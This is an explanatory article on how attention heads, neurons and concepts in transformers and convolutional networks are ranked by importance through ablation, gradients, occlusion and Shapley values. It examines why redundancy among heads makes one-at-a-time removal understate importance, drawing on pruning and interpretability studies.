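# Ranking attention heads and units by importance in transformers: why gradient and occlusion methods fail under redundancy

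## What does it mean to rank heads and units by importance?

An importance ranking sorts the parts of a neural network by how much the network's output depends on each one. Researchers usually produce the ranking by ablation, which means disabling a part, running the model again and seeing how much worse it does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares this to a knockout experiment in biology, where disabling a gene gives a clue to its function.

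"Importance" can refer to several quantities, so two researchers can rank the same parts of a model in opposite orders without either making a mistake. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general framework for scores of this kind, traces the differences to three choices: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure, and how to combine the results of many possible removals into one score per part. The framework covers input features, but the same choices arise for a model's internal parts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to name the quantity a method targets before they draw conclusions from its scores.

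### The parts of a transformer

Current large language models use the transformer architecture. Such a model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

The model keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits.

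A layer usually consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token to another, and it does so through several heads working in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. For a token i, the head then does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of each token j up to and including i, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax. The results are the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which sum to 1.
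2. It averages the value vectors with these weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
3. It multiplies rᵢ by an output matrix and adds the product to token i's residual stream.

An attention layer is often described as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and summing the outputs. Each head therefore makes a separate contribution, which can be removed without changing the other heads in its layer. The base version of BERT, an early language model used in many studies of heads, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

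The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons, and a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Layer normalisation also rescales the vector before a layer uses it and again before the unembedding. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scaling. The divisor depends on the whole sum, so removing one head's contribution changes the scale of all the others. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against relying too heavily on the additive picture, partly for this reason. The contributions do add up, but later MLPs, normalisations and attention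 layers respond non-linearly to a change in the sum, so removing a head does not simply subtract its contribution from the output.

### Units and measures of performance

A unit is any part of the model that a researcher can score and remove. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) counts anything that adds its output to the residual stream, including heads, MLP layers and single neurons. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) also includes directions in activation space. An activation is any value that the model computes on the way to its output. If d is a direction of length one and x is an activation vector, the dot product x·d gives the amount of d in x, and subtracting (x·d)d from x removes it.

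A concept is a direction, or a cluster of activations, that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as positive sentiment. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. This precaution is useful in ranking because a high score for a direction is evidence that the output depends on it, not that its label is right.

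A standard test of performance, which Li and Janson also use, is a prompt that describes Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, correctly completes it with "John". Accuracy is the share of such prompts for which the model gives the right name the highest probability. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right name, averaged over prompts. The logit difference is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

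The choice of metric can reorder a ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that accuracy stays the same until a change crosses a threshold. If several heads all push towards the right answer, accuracy can assign all the importance to the one that happens to cross the threshold, or none to any of them. Probability distorts importance differently, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference most, since it moves continuously and roughly in proportion to what each part adds, but it also rises when a change only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

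### Ablation and gates

Ablating a unit means replacing its output with another value, and researchers differ over which value to use. The simplest choice is zero. Another is the unit's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to disturb the rest of the model. A third is the unit's output on a different input. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacement. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

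To reduce the second effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that damages the model least. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, for the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small, this optimal constant caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero and 33.0% of the loss caused by the average. On that task, then, most of what zero ablation scored as importance came from the inserted zero. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking with a reference ranking, made by replacing the unit's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. The correlation with the reference was 0.907 for the optimal constant and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results cover one small model on one narrow task, but they are reason enough to check what replaced the removed units in any ranking.

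A single notation can describe all of these experiments. Let N be the set of units under study, and give each unit i a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. The rest of the model then receives

gᵢ × (the unit's own output) + (1 − gᵢ) × (the replacement value).

Setting the gate to 1 leaves the unit unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the unit, and values in between weaken it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) puts such gates on the heads of BERT and a translation model, and replaces the output of a removed head with zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the gates to whole MLP blocks.

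For any subset S of N, v(S) is the model's performance when the gates of the units in S are set to 1 and the gates of all other units in N are set to 0. The intact model scores v(N). The score with every unit in N removed is v(∅), which leaves only the parts outside N, such as the embeddings and MLPs if the units are heads. If performance is measured by a loss, v is the negative of that loss, so that higher is always better.

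A set of n units has 2ⁿ subsets. BERT's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³, and *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) calls evaluating them all intractable. Practical methods examine only a tiny fraction of these subsets, and much of the disagreement between rankings comes from methods examining different ones.

Closing a gate in an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so a unit's direct effect can differ from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when we swap the unit's contribution for the replacement value only at the end of the residual stream and keep all other units' outputs fixed. Differences in v measure the total effect, which is the change in the output when we make the swap at the unit itself and recompute everything after it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes both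 definitions from causal inference.

### Necessity, sufficiency and credit

A unit's necessity is how much performance falls when only that unit is removed from the model. It equals v(N) − v(N∖i), where N∖i is all the units except i. Most ablation studies report this quantity.

Sufficiency is how much performance returns when a unit is restored to a model with every unit removed, v({i}) − v(∅). One unit seldom restores much by itself, so researchers often test a group S and compare v(S) with v(N). *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, does this by setting every component outside a hypothesised circuit to zero and checking whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour.

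Importance can be defined as a unit's share of the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅). The best-known rule for dividing the gain is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If the units are switched on one at a time, unit i's share is the resulting change in performance when it comes on, averaged over all possible orders. The shares add up exactly to the whole gain. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) scores the heads of multilingual models this way.

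A unit's necessity, sufficiency and credit can differ widely, as a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In this circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, each unit has a necessity of 1, because removing either one breaks the behaviour. Each has a sufficiency of 0, because neither produces the behaviour alone. Whichever unit is added second produces the whole gain, so averaging over the two orders gives each a credit of one half.

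Many studies instead test sufficiency with activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on a contrasting input and reruns the rest of the model. Copying a value from a prompt where the model succeeds into a run where it fails shows whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction shows whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models (models that score the answers of other models), has a separate mode for each direction, one to find components that must stay intact and one to find components that can change the model's judgement on their own.

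Patching and gates can give different answers about whether a component is sufficient. In the Nobel circuit, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" because the copied value already includes the head's contribution. With gates, the neuron alone scores 0 because the head that feeds it is closed. A patching result also doesn't determine the result of an ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the two interventions depend on different quantities, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

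### What rankings are for

Explaining a behaviour usually means finding out what the model did on the inputs in question. Direct and total effects in the intact model are relevant to this, and credit is attractive if the explanation must account for all of the performance. A researcher looking for a circuit, a small set of units that carries out the task, needs to know whether the set is sufficient on its own.

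Pruning aims to make a model smaller or faster. Michel and colleagues found that cutting half of BERT's heads raised its speed by up to 17.5% when it processed many examples at once. A pruning choice is judged by v(N∖R), the performance left after removing a whole set R. Necessity scores from the intact model may not predict this well, because the first few cuts change the model on which the scores were measured.

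Editing, finally, means changing a behaviour by altering the units behind it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews such experiments, including one in which applying a negative multiplier to colour-related heads made an image-captioning model leave out colours. One unit that can produce a behaviour may be enough to strengthen it, but suppressing the behaviour requires dealing with every unit that could produce it, including units that make no difference as long as the others are present.

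### When two heads can do the same job

Suppose two heads can each supply the name "John", and either one is enough for the right answer. Then v is 1 with both heads, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. Removing one head changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0, although each has a sufficiency of 1 and a credit of one half. These heads rank below the two units of the Nobel circuit by necessity, above them by sufficiency and level with them by credit. Real heads overlap less neatly, and removing one of a pair usually lowers performance a little, but necessity still understates their importance. Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it leaves performance about the same. Here the rest of the model includes the other head, so an engineer who pruned from the bottom of a necessity ranking would remove both and lose the behaviour.

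## How were units ranked in convolutional networks?

Gradient and occlusion scores became common in computer vision when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position, and later layers apply their own filters to these maps. After each convolution, a ReLU function usually replaces every negative number with zero. Near the output, many networks average each map over all positions (average pooling) and pass the averages to a linear layer, which computes one logit per class. The units that researchers score in such a network are usually whole feature maps or concepts.

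### From pixels to concepts

Researchers first used gradients and occlusion to rank parts of the input image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started with a linear classifier. Its class score is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values, so the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative. For colour images, they took the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

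They used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge without training on object locations, and had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which did train on locations, had an error of 29.9%. Salient pixels therefore tend to fall on the object. The result is weaker evidence about which pixels the classifier relied on, partly because a separate colour-segmentation step expanded each map into a full object outline.

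Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activation is thus a poor guide to importance. Occlusion measures the effect of removing a region completely, whereas saliency uses a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change.

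Later methods scored what the network computes internally. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) identifies TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors; Kim and colleagues, 2018) as the first importance score for concepts. A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, v. TCAV then takes the derivative of the class score along v, which shows how the score changes when the activation moves slightly towards the concept.

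TCAV depends on people to choose the concepts and find the images. ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction, 2019) removed this step. It cuts images of one class into segments of several sizes, groups the segments' activations with k-means clustering, and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept. It still ranks the concepts with TCAV. ConceptSHAP changed the scoring instead, giving each concept its Shapley value.

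CRAFT (2023) changed both steps. It finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation vector a as a sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, where the vᵢ are concept directions and the uᵢ are the amounts of each concept, with no negative numbers in either. Unlike k-means, NMF can represent several concepts in one image. Fel and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, in the second-last layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. NMF reconstructed the activations almost as well as PCA (a relative error of 0.57, against 0.54 for PCA) and found much more stable concepts when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images.

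To score a concept, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times and records how much the output varies. The concept's score, called a Sobol index, is the share of that variance that would remain on average if all the other concepts were held fixed:

score of i = E[Var(y | all multipliers except i's)] / Var(y).

This score can detect redundancy because it varies all the concepts together. In the earlier example, either of two units is enough for the right answer. If each is switched on or off with probability one half, the output is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so its variance is 3/16. A unit changes the output only when the other is off, so the variance that remains once the other unit is fixed averages ½ × ¼ = 1/8. Dividing 1/8 by 3/16 gives each unit a score of 2/3, although removing either one alone from the intact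 model has no effect. Research on convolutional networks had thus already produced measures that go beyond removing one unit at a time.

### The case in which the methods agree

Suppose that the concepts lie just before the output layer, after average pooling. The class logit is then a linear function of the pooled activation, y = w·a + b, and substituting a = Σ uᵢvᵢ gives

y = b + Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·w).

Three standard scores for concept i follow from this equation:

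- **Gradient times activation:** the derivative of y with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ·w, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives uᵢ(vᵢ·w).
- **Integrated gradients from zero:** this method multiplies uᵢ by the average derivative between zero and the actual activation. The derivative is the same everywhere, so the result is again uᵢ(vᵢ·w).
- **Occlusion to zero:** setting uᵢ to zero deletes one term from the sum, and y changes by uᵢ(vᵢ·w).

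The appendix of Fel and colleagues gives integrated gradients an extra factor of one half, apparently because of an algebra mistake, but this doesn't change the ranking. RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep concept i, gives different numbers in the same order. The plain derivative is vᵢ·w, without the factor uᵢ, so TCAV's directional derivative can rank concepts differently even here. It gives a high score to a concept with a large output-layer weight, even in an image that hardly contains that concept.

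The agreement extends to the necessity, sufficiency and Shapley value defined earlier, if y is the measure of performance. Removing concept i then lowers y by uᵢ(vᵢ·w) whichever other concepts are present, so the three values are identical and no concept can compensate for the loss of another. This holds for the logit but not for accuracy, whose threshold can make concepts look redundant again.

Fel and colleagues proved that the three scores and RISE are optimal in this setting on three tests. The first removes concepts from the most important to the least and measures the area under the deletion curve. The second produces a curve by adding concepts to an empty representation. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of the group's scores, and all four methods reach a correlation of 1. The proofs concern the reconstructed activation Σ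 uᵢvᵢ, so they don't cover what the factorisation misses, which is substantial at a relative error of 0.57.

They also applied eight scoring methods at four depths of ResNet50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, scores tended to be more faithful closer to the output. ResNet50 has no attention heads, so part of the difficulty comes from scoring units far from the output rather than from the transformer architecture.

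### What changes inside a transformer

Researchers usually want to rank heads throughout a transformer. Most heads act partly through later, non-linear layers, so the linear case applies only to their direct effects. If a researcher holds the final normalisation's divisor constant, the heads' direct contributions to a logit add up, as concepts' contributions do in the output layer of ResNet50. Many heads write to the residual stream in parallel, so several can supply the same information to a later unit.

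Concept extraction needs a change as well. NMF requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees, but transformers often use GeLU, a smoother function whose outputs can be slightly negative. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses convex NMF, which accepts negative activations and requires each concept to be a weighted average of observed activations. Extracting concepts from heads would require convex NMF even in a model with ReLU, since a head's output is a linear function of its values and can have either sign. The same paper reports that masking one concept at a time has little effect in video transformers.

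Negative numbers also caused trouble for layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and divides it backwards among the units that contributed to it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) shows how this can happen when a residual connection adds two vectors. If one contributes 1,000 to an entry and the other −999, the entry is 1, and a proportional division assigns them relevances of 1,000 and −999. These scores add up to the right total, but they are very large and nearly cancel out. The paper's method rescales them so that neither vector receives more than the total.

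### Redundancy in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks have redundancy too. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in a small fully connected network, an 11-layer convolutional network and a 50-layer residual network. They set units to zero because replacing them with their averages did more damage. Li and Janson later found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Zeroing may have done less damage in the earlier networks because ReLU units often output zero anyway.

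Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of units in random order and found that networks trained on correct labels lost accuracy more slowly than networks that had memorised random ones. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that generalised best also tolerated ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, protected networks against ablation up to the fraction of units it had switched off. Beyond that fraction, networks trained on random labels deteriorated quickly. They suggest that a network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of the same information. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map using statistics from a batch of images, made convolutional networks substantially more robust to ablation.

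They also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. The rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the fully connected network and −0.428 in the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed alone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites another 2018 study that found the same result when units were removed one at a time, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they were removed cumulatively. The proposed explanation is redundancy, so the literature on convolutional networks already included a warning about removing one unit at a time.

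A unit can also score low because its effect is averaged over classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that individual feature maps mattered much more for particular classes than for overall accuracy. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), an ablation can reduce accuracy on one class and raise it on others, leaving the total unchanged. Such a unit may have no substitute despite its low score, and measuring accuracy on each class separately reveals its effect.

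The closest parallel with transformers comes from deleting whole layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, with a 110-layer ResNet. A ResNet consists of blocks that add their output to their input, as the layers of a transformer do:

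yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Deleting one of the ResNet's 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where accuracy fell modestly. When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly and was only about 0.2 after ten deletions.

They explain this by counting paths through the network. Data can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path. The count can't be the whole explanation, because deleting any block halves the number of paths, yet some blocks matter more than others. The block after a deletion probably also copes better because it receives a vector in a familiar form, whereas the next layer in VGG receives features it wasn't trained to process.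 The comparison isn't perfectly matched either, since one layer is a larger share of VGG than one block is of the ResNet.

Transformers behave much like the ResNet. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment on a language model and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, almost imperceptibly. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, likewise report that vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. Residual connections therefore probably account for much of the robustness that people attribute to self-attention, though none of these experiments compares otherwise identical transformers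 with and without them.

Direct comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers are hard to interpret. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) deleted random portions of the features entering each block. A large vision transformer remained robust with up to 25% of them missing, while ResNet50 lost much of its accuracy when the deletions came in early layers. The paper cautions that the architectures differ too much for a side-by-side comparison to mean much. Deleting patch features in the transformer's last layer had no effect, but the paper attributes this to the classifier not using them, so the result isn't evidence of redundancy.

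In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) made a more controlled comparison by changing one component at a time, though they removed image patches rather than internal units. For each image, they found the smallest sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence, then counted how many smaller subsets still preserved at least half. ResNet50 had about 300 such subsets per image, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, had about 5,400, which suggests that attention wasn't the deciding factor. Versions of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T with smaller receptive fields had about 4,300 and 3,100, and replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation in those versions reduced the counts to about 940 and 670. Removing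 patches is a poor substitute for testing the units themselves, because batch normalisation made these networks lose confidence faster as patches disappeared but made the networks in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues more tolerant of missing units.

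## How redundant are attention heads?

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested how many attention heads could be removed from two trained models without much loss in performance. The first model translated English into French, using a six-layer encoder to process the English sentence and a six-layer decoder to generate the French one. It had three kinds of attention: among encoder tokens, among decoder tokens, and from decoder tokens to the encoder's output, which is called encoder-decoder attention. Each of its attention layers had 16 heads. The second model was BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

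### Removing heads in 2019

Michel and colleagues first removed one head at a time from a translation model. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100, and the intact model scored 36.05. Removing a head changed the score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads, and half of those removals raised it. The largest drop was about half a point. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed one at a time with little effect.

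These results alone don't establish redundancy, because some of the heads may simply do nothing useful on the task.

Next, they reduced one layer at a time to a single head, testing each head in turn and keeping the one that performed best. This lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. When they chose the head using separate data, there was still no significant change for any of BERT's layers or for half of the translation model's layers.

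In these tests, the other layers kept all their heads. To test cumulative cuts, Michel and colleagues ranked the heads across the whole model by a gradient-based score and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm. On other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, and neither model worked acceptably with one head per layer unless it was retrained. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone gave worse results than the gradient score. Voita and colleagues, who used learned gates in work done at the same time, also found that a translation model could do without many of its heads.

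When each layer of BERT is cut to its best head separately, the losses add up to only 3.3 percentage points. If the layers didn't interact, cutting them all at once should produce about the same total loss. The sharp drop from gradient-ranked pruning suggests that heads in different layers were redundant with one another. The comparison is rough because the gradient ranking didn't necessarily keep the best head in each layer.

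Some parts of the translation model were much less expendable. Cutting the last encoder-decoder layer to its best head lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU points, and by 18.89 on a second test set when the head had been chosen beforehand. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, whereas the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. The decoder can access the English sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, which may be why it needs more heads there. But that can't fully explain it, because most of the earlier encoder-decoder layers worked well with one head.

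### Removing whole attention layers

Most current language models have only a decoder, so they have no encoder-decoder attention. Engineers who want to speed them up often remove entire attention layers, which is a harsher test than removing a few heads. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its average score on a collection of benchmarks fell by 1.8%. *GatePrune* (2025) removed 13 of 40 attention layers from a Llama model, using a score computed from the query and key weights without running the model. The pruned model predicted text about as well as one pruned using data. Because both models were pruned, the comparison is better evidence that the selection method works than that the removed layers mattered little.

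MLP layers are much harder to remove. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites these average accuracies across several tasks:

| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| LLaMA | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed above 0.6 with up to 12 attention layers removed but fell below 0.3 with four MLP layers removed. Random guessing gives about 0.25.

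These figures are for selected layers, so they don't show that a model can lose any eight attention layers. In its own experiments, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. These layers add little to the residual stream and tend to be late in the network. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) also concentrates on the upper layers, but removes only the query and key weights. The affected heads can no longer weight tokens selectively, but they keep their value and output matrices, so this is a milder intervention than removing the heads.

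### A null result in a model of cells

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports redundancy in Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes active in a cell as its tokens. The version used for the ablations has 324 heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. Kendiukhov used the attention between pairs of genes to predict which genes would change their activity when an experiment suppressed another gene. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704, which means that a gene that changed had a 70.4% probability of getting a higher score than one that didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

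Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation and set the top-ranked ones to zero. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 gave scores of 0.704, 0.704, 0.703 and 0.701, none significantly different from the intact model's. Kendiukhov concludes that the signal is distributed redundantly across the network.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the score appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13, which later computation can't change. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly the same, and so did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, whereas removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. The match with known regulation was strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have had no way of affecting the score. The top ten heads did affect the model's output, though. Making their attention uniform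 changed the output logits 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads.

The random controls are also hard to interpret. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, but removing 50 made no significant difference. The ranking measured resemblance to known biology, so there was no particular reason to expect the top heads to be important for prediction. The experiment is good evidence that a head can look meaningful without affecting a given outcome, but much weaker evidence that other heads compensated for the missing ones.

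### Hidden patches and removed heads

Vision transformers' reputation for robustness comes largely from a different kind of experiment. Jiang and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, which found that with half of each image randomly removed, the vision transformer DeiT-S still reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%.

This test removes information from the image but leaves every head in place. A model can be robust to missing patches without being robust to missing heads, and the reverse is also true. A vision transformer with a single head that averages the evidence from all patches could still classify an image with some patches missing, because the remaining ones would indicate the same class, but it would fail without its head. A model with two identical heads that both read one crucial patch would still work without either one of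 the heads, but not without the patch.

Tolerance to missing patches can also change greatly while the number of heads stays the same. In the counts described earlier, DeiT-S had about 2,400 patch subsets per image that preserved at least half of its confidence, while a version trained to imitate a convolutional network had about 470. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that vision transformers tolerate the loss of almost any single layer. This finding is more relevant to internal redundancy, but it doesn't show how many individual heads can be removed.

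### Why transformers have spare heads

Dropout is a plausible cause of this redundancy, since Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks withstand it by storing several copies of the same information. But dropout usually switches off individual numbers rather than whole heads, so the copies needn't be in separate heads. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for ablations even in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

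Another possibility is that large networks have more units than they need. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes earlier findings that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. It also cites Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found that a random sample of the neurons in a middle layer often works almost as well as the full layer on later tasks. Both results concern neurons, and heads may behave differently because there are far fewer of them and each does a larger computation.

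*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which training itself could create redundancy. Weight decay, a standard part of training, continually shrinks a model's weights and so favours solutions in which the sum of their squares is small. Suppose that the correct token's logit must exceed the others by a margin c, and that p heads can each contribute to it, with head i contributing an amount wᵢ. In a simplified version of the argument, weight decay minimises Σwᵢ² while the contributions still add up to c. If one head does everything, the penalty is c². If all p heads share the work equally, it is

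p × (c/p)² = c²/p.

Sharing across four heads reduces the penalty to a quarter. Removing one head then takes away only a quarter of the margin, which may not be enough to change the answer.

The paper tests a related prediction about grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The delay should be shorter when more equivalent solutions are available, and in the experiments it was. Models with the fewest equivalent solutions hadn't grokked after 50,000 training steps. However, the theory applies only once the training loss is negligible and weight decay dominates. Large language models never reach that point, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly, so it's unclear how much of their redundancy the theory explains.

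Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after successive epochs, or passes through the training data. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score. Importance had become concentrated in fewer heads, whereas weight decay should spread it more evenly among heads that do the same job. Both could happen in one model if training spreads the useful computation across some heads and leaves others contributing little.

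*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for heads that contribute little. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. Some heads put the surplus weight on the beginning-of-text token, and the paper argues that these "sink" heads account for much of the redundancy in language models. If so, many heads can be removed because they contribute little, even though no other head duplicates them.

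Sink heads aren't always disposable, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that Pythia language models use to copy a repeated sequence. They repeated the search with rarer and more common tokens and found a core of connections that was present every time. Connections that appeared with only one kind of token disproportionately involved sink heads and heads with diffuse attention. Adding these connections to the core raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 to 3.

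### Task, metric and model

The same layers can be dispensable for one task and essential for another. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the upper layers of several language models. Some of the models still did surprisingly well on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news articles, but all of them fell to chance on maths exercises. The paper suggests that every token in such an exercise matters to the answer, so the model has to keep attending to earlier tokens even in the upper layers. The importance of individual heads is more stable within a single task. Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head on two test sets from different sources, and found a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of results.

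The choice of metric can matter just as much. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved by 0.92, though some of that gain may come from using the same benchmark to decide which heads were redundant. But the model reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised training passages word for word, so it had needed at least some of the removed heads to recite its training data.

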